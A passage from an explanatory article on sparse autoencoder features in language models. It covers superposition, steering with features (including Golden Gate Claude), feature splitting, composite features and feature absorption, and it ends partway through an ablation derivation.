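# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features: causal relevance, feature splitting, feature absorption and combination

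## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how is it used to steer a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its units, called features, may number in the millions, but it uses only a few of them to reconstruct each snapshot of that activity. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a programming error or words that begin with S. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal activity, so researchers can steer the model by turning a feature up or down while the model runs, then observe what it writes. Researchers disagree about whether features are parts of the model's own computation or a convenient description of it, and much of the disagreement depends on how autoencoders learn and what exactly steering changes.

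### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long vector of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the usual picture, in which a channel called the residual stream runs from the first layer to the last, and each layer reads the vector there and writes into it. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. An activation has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments.

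Single entries are hard to interpret, because most seem to respond to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis looks for meaning in directions instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the classic case from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly the vector for "queen". On this hypothesis an activation $x$ is a weighted sum

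$$x = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. For any one token, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in the extra concepts by letting directions overlap a little. This leaves room for many more concepts because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, any concept with an overlapping direction also appears faintly present.

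Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small network to store five properties of its input in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so storing them in overlapping directions causes little interference. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this result carries over to real networks, but most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that real networks use superposition.

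### The autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions and the weights without knowing either in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the standard form. An encoder computes how strongly each feature fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The vector $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's own activation. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

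$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction, the vector that feature $i$ adds when it fires. The vectors $w_i$ and $d_i$ need not be the same. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the number of features is its width.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big].$$

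The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for lower activation. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means higher sparsity and, at a given width, usually a worse reconstruction.

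Three designs enforce sparsity differently. A ReLU autoencoder uses the L1 penalty to push weak activations to zero. The TopK autoencoder, presented in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and penalises the number of active features directly.

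Templeton and colleagues trained three large dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Outside AI companies, much of the research uses Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor for Gemma 3, which offers widths from about 16,000 to a million features and target L0 values between 10 and 150.

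The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little feature activation, but has no term for whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that features matching human concepts are the best way to achieve this. When they are not, training sometimes divides one concept among several features (feature splitting) or leaves a general feature inactive where a more specific feature already includes its direction (feature absorption).

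### How features get their labels

The features of a trained autoencoder are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect passages that activate the feature, usually those that activate it most strongly. A person can read twenty of these passages and guess what the feature represents, but labeling millions of features requires a second language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded activations over ten million tokens. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They estimated that a million descriptions would cost about $200.

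A score then measures how well the description predicts when the feature activates. A scoring model receives the description and new passages. In detection scoring, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, it estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

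A feature's label depends on which excerpts it is based on. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples are clear but miss much of what the feature responds to, while descriptions based on examples from evenly spaced activation levels can become too broad to mean anything. A label that is too general can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" scored well because the method gave too little weight to the many other uses of "stop" on which the feature does not fire.

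More recent work gives reason to distrust the score of any single feature, which is a problem for steering because someone has to pick one feature and rely on its label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one thing at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. They judged detection the most stable of the four metrics they tried. Even so, with a new random draw, stable differences between features accounted for only about 18% of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. Averages over many features were stable, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected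 by chance.

### Steering, step by step

Jørgensen and Hansen describe a now-common steering procedure that Templeton and colleagues used. The autoencoder encodes an activation $x$ into feature activations, then decodes them to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the reconstruction leaves out. To steer the model, the procedure sets the activation of a chosen feature $i$ to a fixed value $\alpha$, leaves the other features unchanged, and decodes again. It then adds $\varepsilon$ back and passes the result to the next layer. These steps repeat at every token.

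Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three features: "bridges" with direction (1, 0), "money" with (0, 1) and "fog" with (0.6, −0.8). Each feature uses the same vector to encode and to decode, with an encoder offset of −0.5 and no decoder offset. The model is partway through a sentence about money, and the activation is (0.2, 2.0).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
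| Encode | bridges: 0.2 − 0.5, negative; money: 2.0 − 0.5; fog: 0.12 − 1.6 − 0.5, negative | bridges 0, money 1.5, fog 0 |
| Decode and record the error | 1.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.5) | error (0.2, 0.5) |
| Fix "bridges" at 4 | other features unchanged | bridges 4, money 1.5, fog 0 |
| Decode again | 4 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) | (4, 1.5) |
| Add the error back | (4, 1.5) + (0.2, 0.5) | (4.2, 2.0) |

The activation has moved by exactly 4 × (1, 0). In general the decoder is linear, so everything except the chosen feature cancels:

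$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Steering an inactive feature therefore means adding a multiple of its decoder direction. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation.

Adding the error back matters because models still perform much worse on reconstructions than on their own activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. With the error restored, steering changes the activations only along the chosen direction. However, any part of the concept that the autoencoder failed to capture also remains unchanged.

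The example also shows interference between features. Steering didn't target "fog", but running the encoder again on the steered activation gives "fog" a value of 0.6 × 4.2 − 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.42. With only two dimensions, the example exaggerates the overlap. Real activations have more room between feature directions, though the vectors added in steering are often very large.

Templeton and colleagues measured $\alpha$ in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the training text, and usually used values between −10 and 10. They typically had to go outside the feature's natural range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed one feature alone, whereas in ordinary text several related features would fire with it. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely.

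### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues used a feature from the 34-million-feature dictionary. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text, and on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. When they fixed the feature at 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

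Anthropic put this version of the model online for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement distinguished steering from telling the model to play a part or training it further, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

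The demonstration was good evidence that the feature's name didn't fit merely by chance. The researchers had named the feature from the texts that activate it, and the name correctly predicted what happened when they turned it on in conversations unrelated to bridges. But they had chosen the feature because it was easy to interpret, and they held it on every token at ten times the highest activation it reached in the training text. The demonstration therefore doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strength.

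### Three claims

People often summarise results like this by saying that the model "has a feature for" the Golden Gate Bridge. This combines three claims that need separate tests: that the feature activates in response to the concept, that the model uses the feature, and that the feature can be used to control the model's behaviour reliably.

On the input side, a feature matches its concept if it fires only when the concept is present and does so every time. Templeton and colleagues tested the first condition on four hand-picked features by having Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activating texts for each, and the strong activations matched their labels well. They found the second condition much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. Failures of the second condition are also easy to miss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues,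 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature that looks like a detector for words starting with S and fires on most of them, but not on "short".

Whether the model uses a feature depends on what later layers do with it. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature could respond consistently to something "and then have no function". On two prompts, they found a correlation of only 0.12 between how strongly features fired and how much ablating them changed the output. A good label doesn't show that the model uses a feature either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. Their label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normally trained autoencoders.

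A feature is reliable for steering only if turning it up produces the behaviour its label describes, across different prompts and at strengths that leave the rest of the output intact. Pushing a model's activations strongly along a direction can change what it writes even if the model rarely uses that direction. A feature can also steer a model when the texts that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words related to reputation.

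## Why does one concept become several features in a larger dictionary?

Researchers choose the width of a dictionary before training, and the choice changes which features they find. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several widths on a one-layer language model. Their best-known example is base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

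Together, the three features covered roughly the same text as the original one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text inside. Split features can also affect the output differently. One feature in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. A narrower feature in the largest of the three dictionaries fired on "the" in writing about machine learning and made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

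Splitting didn't follow a strict tree, since features at one dictionary size could both divide and merge to form those at the next. Bricken and colleagues still conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely. If so, choosing the right dictionary size matters less than it seems to. Later work has mostly tested this conjecture, with conflicting results.

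### Why narrower features lower the loss

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a toy example to show how splitting happens. Suppose a model represents a text about a cat as "pet" + "cat", and a text about a dog as "pet" + "dog". The three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The table shows the paper's arrangement for each number of features, with every decoder direction scaled to length 1.

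| Features | Decoder directions | Active per text | Squared error | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If a dictionary has only one feature for texts about cats and dogs, that feature fires on both and reconstructs them identically, so some error remains. With two features, one fires on cats and the other on dogs, which removes the error. No feature then fires on pets in general, although both still contain the "pet" direction. With three features, one can again fire on all pets, but only if two features fire on each text.

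A sparsity limit discourages the autoencoder from activating a general feature alongside a specific one. The two combined features have a lower total activation than the three separate ones, and so a smaller L1 penalty. Both arrangements reconstruct the texts perfectly, so the combined pair has the lower loss even when a third feature is available. A TopK autoencoder that allows one active feature per text can't use the separate arrangement at all. A general feature can therefore disappear because the dictionary has too few features for the whole family, or because the sparsity limit allows too few of them to be active at once.

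### Counting splits

Some splits do little harm. Chanin and colleagues found one in the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with lower-case "l", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with upper-case "L". The general concept can still be detected by checking whether either feature fires, and the distinction is useful for some purposes. A general concept is much harder to recover when it has split into hundreds of features, or when features for single words fire in place of the general feature in some cases, a failure called absorption.

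Chanin and colleagues count splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that may look at only $k$ features. They first train a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They keep the $k$ features with the largest weights and train a new probe on those alone, repeating this for each $k$ from 1 to 15. They score each probe by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

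$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tokens the probe correctly identifies, $FP$ the number it wrongly includes and $FN$ the number it misses. If adding one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that as a split.

If half of all L tokens were lower-case and each feature detected its half perfectly, one feature alone would score 0.67 and the two together would score 1. Chanin and colleagues describe smaller rises, of 0.05 to 0.1, in cases like this one, which suggests that the first feature alone detects much of what the two detect together. For the letter N, adding a second feature to the probe leaves the score about the same, so by this measure N has not split.

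Across Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, they found more splits per letter at lower L0, as we would expect from the pet example. The measure is limited because they chose the 0.03 threshold by looking at examples, and because it needs labelled data, so it can find splits only in concepts that someone has labelled. It also misses the smallest fragments, since a feature that covers a single word will usually add too little to F1 to count.

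### What a larger dictionary adds

If features only split, larger dictionaries would describe the same content in finer detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries also contain anything new. They used two Gemma Scope dictionaries and eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Their method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes.

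If adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the feature supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the feature repeats content the smaller dictionary already had. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they called a feature novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They called the rest reconstruction features, and used each group of these to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of adding it alongside them.

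By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where that feature fired, the smallest dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The researchers could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping the rest, and both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

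So a narrow dictionary blurs distinctions and also leaves some content out. A researcher who finds no feature for a concept in it can't conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept. The exact share of novel features depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues set by exploring their data and lowered to 0.4 for Gemma.

### Composite features

Some reconstruction features closely resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, and the larger dictionary seemed to have combined those concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six features can represent three colours and three shapes separately, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one.

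The saving is the same as for the pets, but here neither concept implies the other. Colour and shape can be completely independent and still share one composite feature if the pair occurs often enough to justify including it in the dictionary. The nine features contain no information that the six lacked. A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model treats "blue square" as a basic concept, when it stores colour and shape separately.

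Leask and colleagues looked for composite features in a GPT-2 dictionary by training a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on its 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-autoencoder was trained to reconstruct each direction from a set of 2,304 meta-features, and used about four on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

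In a test of the decompositions, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts, called meta-features, and tried to pick out the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the other four candidates were random features. The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, and replacing them with their nearest equivalents from that dictionary made the decomposition only slightly worse.

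This is good evidence that many features in a wide dictionary share components that a narrower one represents separately. It is less certain how fully those components account for the features, because the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest of the "Einstein" direction might be what distinguishes Einstein from any other famous German scientist, and the model might well use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible features, and advised researchers to try several widths for each task. They studied two language models but none of the very large dictionaries.

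### Concepts that vary continuously

Dates and colours vary smoothly, whereas the examples so far treat concepts as separate items. A model may represent such smoothly varying concepts along a curve or surface, called a manifold. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 features traces a cycle through the days of the week.

A feature adds a multiple of one fixed direction, so it can't follow a curve. Suppose the days of the year lie on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder may activate only one feature per date. It can then place $n$ features evenly around the circle, each covering its own stretch, like tiles. The largest squared error, halfway between two features, is

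$$\sin^2(\pi/n).$$

The error is 0.067 with 12 features and 0.017 with 24. Each doubling cuts it to about a quarter but never to zero, so a wider dictionary can always reduce it by dividing the year further. But if two features can be active at once, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to reproduce every date exactly, because each point on the circle is a positive mixture of the two directions on either side of it.

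Peng and colleagues tested whether a few features could recover such shapes. They passed all 366 dates through an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and kept only the activations of twelve month-related features from a dictionary of 131,072. Plotting these activations recovered the curved structure of the dates, and eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. The researchers argue that curved structure is compatible with a fixed set of basic features whose activations overlap. But they picked the features by inspection, and an autoencoder that had tiled the year would also be expected to have twelve month features, so the experiment doesn't decide between the two accounts.

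Geometry also limits what extra features can separate. A feature in a ReLU autoencoder fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that requiring a finite set of features to all fire together cannot isolate a concept exactly if some activation outside the concept is a weighted average of activations inside it. They expect this to matter most when a child concept has to be told apart from the rest of its parent. The proof doesn't cover rules that require only one of several features to fire, which is how the two L features combine.

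### Do general features come back?

Peng and colleagues dispute the idea that features simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, add a limit on how many directions one activation can combine, and call these directions atomic features. They prove that, if the data is varied enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many.

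Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atomic feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The central result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all the atomic features that rank below the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of width $m$ will recover feature $i$ if

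$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer features pass the test, while the common ones stay. The "pet" example fits this account if the two combined features are a temporary stage, which Peng and colleagues compare to molecules that later come apart into atoms.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atomic features falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. The theorem also requires the autoencoder to use the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. For parent and child features, it guarantees only that they fire on the right inputs. The child's decoder direction, which is used for steering, may still have some of the parent's direction subtracted from it.

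The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different text will share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary will contain parents and children together, so a general feature that disappeared through splitting should return.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active features rose with width, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

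For the first prediction, they counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the features in the dictionaries of width 4,096, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Retraining the Gemini dictionary from a different random start barely changed the 73%. When they compared the inputs on which features fire instead of the decoder directions, the shares were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. In synthetic data, where atomic features exist by construction, more than 90% persisted by that measure, even at a stricter threshold. The lower shares for Gemini and Nemotron may mean that some of their features are not atomic, although real activations are also harder to fit.

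This result is compatible with most of what Leask and colleagues found, because Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small dictionary survives in a larger one, while Leask and colleagues asked how much of the larger one is new. About 3,000 features persisted from the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096, and they make up just over 2% of the widest dictionary. Most features in the widest dictionary have not yet been tested against a larger one.

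The second prediction also held up. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 16,384 on different collections of text, including one pair that separated Wikipedia-based data from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in another dictionary. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections can't explain all of the agreement.

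They tested the third prediction on word beginnings, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. At every level of these hierarchies, the best single feature detected its category most accurately, on average, at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. For words that start with "a", a general feature disappears and then returns. The table shows the share of words with each beginning that activate the Gemini feature closest to "starts with a".

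| Width | Active features | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary width of 2,048, separate features fired in place of the general "a" feature on most words that begin with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each contained part of the general "a" direction. At 131,072, the general feature reappeared alongside the narrower ones.

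The second column shows that the number of active features rose with width, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active features at the smaller widths too, the dip disappeared. They concluded that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. That could also explain much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries became 128 times wider while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. In the pet example, those conditions favour composites. Peng and colleagues suspect that overly strict sparsity also caused splitting in Anthropic's large dictionaries, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature has close neighbours for Alcatraz and the Presidio. They think these directions are similar because they share a San Francisco component that should have its own feature.

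All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which produce vectors for search and comparison. Peng and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the final vector, which no later layer uses, whereas a language model's activations feed into later layers. The experiments can therefore show that different dictionaries converge on the same features, but not that a model computes with them. Even detection depended on the input, since no dictionary width reliably identified a city's continent until the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name alone.

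Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream. The closest evidence there is less encouraging, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider Gemma Scope dictionaries and in sparser ones. The widest they examined had about 65,000 features, so the general features might still return at greater widths or with more features active at once. Testing that would require training dictionaries on a language model's own activations and varying width and L0 separately.

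## Why does a feature stay silent where its label says it should fire?

In the pet example, the general feature disappeared because every text about a pet was about a cat or a dog. Most general concepts also occur outside any one special case. For example, many words besides "short" start with S, so a dictionary still needs a "starts with S" feature. But that feature doesn't have to fire on "short" if the feature for "short" supplies the same direction. This is called feature absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

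### The toy model

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in synthetic data, where they knew what the autoencoder should recover. They chose four orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space as the true features. Each input was the sum of the true features present in it, all at strength 1. The first feature appeared in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. They trained an autoencoder with four features and an L1 penalty on this data.

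When the true features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed one thing. The second true feature still appeared in 5% of inputs, but only in inputs that also contained the first. The first was now a parent and the second its child, like "starts with S" and "short". The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated true features, but it learned the pair differently:

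| Learned feature | Fires when the input contains | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | the parent without the child | parent |
| Child's | the child | parent + child |

The parent's feature has the correct decoder direction but doesn't fire everywhere it should. This can happen when the encoder direction is the parent's direction minus the child's. An input with the parent alone then gives 1, and an input with both gives 1 − 1 = 0.

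### Why the gap lowers the loss

As in the pets example, both arrangements reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the sparser one. In the toy data, the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. The table compares the sparsity penalty for the pair under each arrangement, with all decoder directions at length 1.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
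| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | parent's feature at 1 | parent's feature at 1 |
| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | both features at 1 | child's feature at 1.41 |
| Active features per input | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Total activation per input | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Whenever the child occurs, absorption reduces the number of active features by one. It reduces total activation by less, because the child's feature has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to supply both directions, but this still lowers the L1 penalty.

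Chanin and colleagues also give a general proof. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and child, both of length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Learned feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child's | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

On an input with the parent alone, only the parent's feature fires, and the reconstruction is $p$. On an input with both, the parent's feature has activation $1-\delta$ and the child's has activation 1, so the reconstruction is

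$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The $\delta$ cancels, so the reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption. If both occur together in a share $q$ of inputs and the parent occurs alone in a share $r$, the average total activation is

$$q(2-\delta) + r.$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, and is lowest at full absorption.

The proof slightly understates the penalty for absorption, because the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises and the penalty ignores that length. The standard loss multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, which changes the total to $q\,(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}) + r$. This total also falls until $\delta = 1$. In this setting, any penalty above zero favours absorption, so weakening the penalty doesn't prevent it.

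*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion for parents and children of any strength. Its argument is that the sum of two vectors at right angles is shorter than their lengths added together (the triangle inequality), so one feature can carry both with less total activation than two features can. The paper also considers TopK autoencoders, where full absorption frees one of the $k$ places among the active features for a feature that can reduce the remaining error. A limit on the number of active features rewards only full absorption, because both features are still active at any $\delta$ below 1, whereas the L1 penalty rewards any increase in $\delta$.

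These arguments prove that the arrangement a researcher would want doesn't have the lowest loss. They leave open whether training always produces the absorbed arrangement, but the toy experiments suggest that it readily does. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern with a batch TopK autoencoder, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one. They trained it on twelve true features, with an average of two active per input.

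### Partial absorption

The first toy model fixed every true feature at strength 1, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's feature no longer went completely silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's feature | Child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
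| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't adjust to changes in the parent's strength. An activation of 1.27 on a decoder direction of length 1 supplies the child in full and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's feature supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent is at full strength and 0.12 when it is at 0.90. When the parent's strength falls below what the child's feature already supplies, the parent's feature does not fire. Chanin and colleagues called this partial absorption.

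Absorption can also weaken the parent's feature when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using first letters as the parent concepts, because they could check the first letter of every input. Their prompts gave Gemma 2 2B several words with their first letters, then another word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that last word and compared it with the Gemma Scope feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

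No dictionary's features performed as well as the probes overall. Letter features in dictionaries with low L0 seldom fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, while those in dictionaries with high L0 fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. Absorption is one possible reason for the missed words.

The clearest case is feature 6510, a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short". It comes from a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, and its F1 is 0.81. The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name the word's first letter, but feature 1085 fires on the word instead of feature 6510. Feature 1085 responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", and nothing in its examples suggests that it is related to first letters in general.

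The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. A researcher looking only for features that closely match the probe would miss it.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They measured how strongly the model favours the correct letter $y$ over the other 25:

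$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for answering with letter $l$. They ablated the features active on "short" one at a time and recorded how far $m$ fell. Ablating feature 1085 lowered it by more than 6. No other feature's effect came close to 0.5.

This result has another possible explanation. The model might need to know which word it is reading before it can name the first letter, and ablating feature 1085 removes the word as well. So the researchers removed only the probe's direction from the feature's decoder direction, using

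$$d' = d - (d \cdot s)\,s,$$

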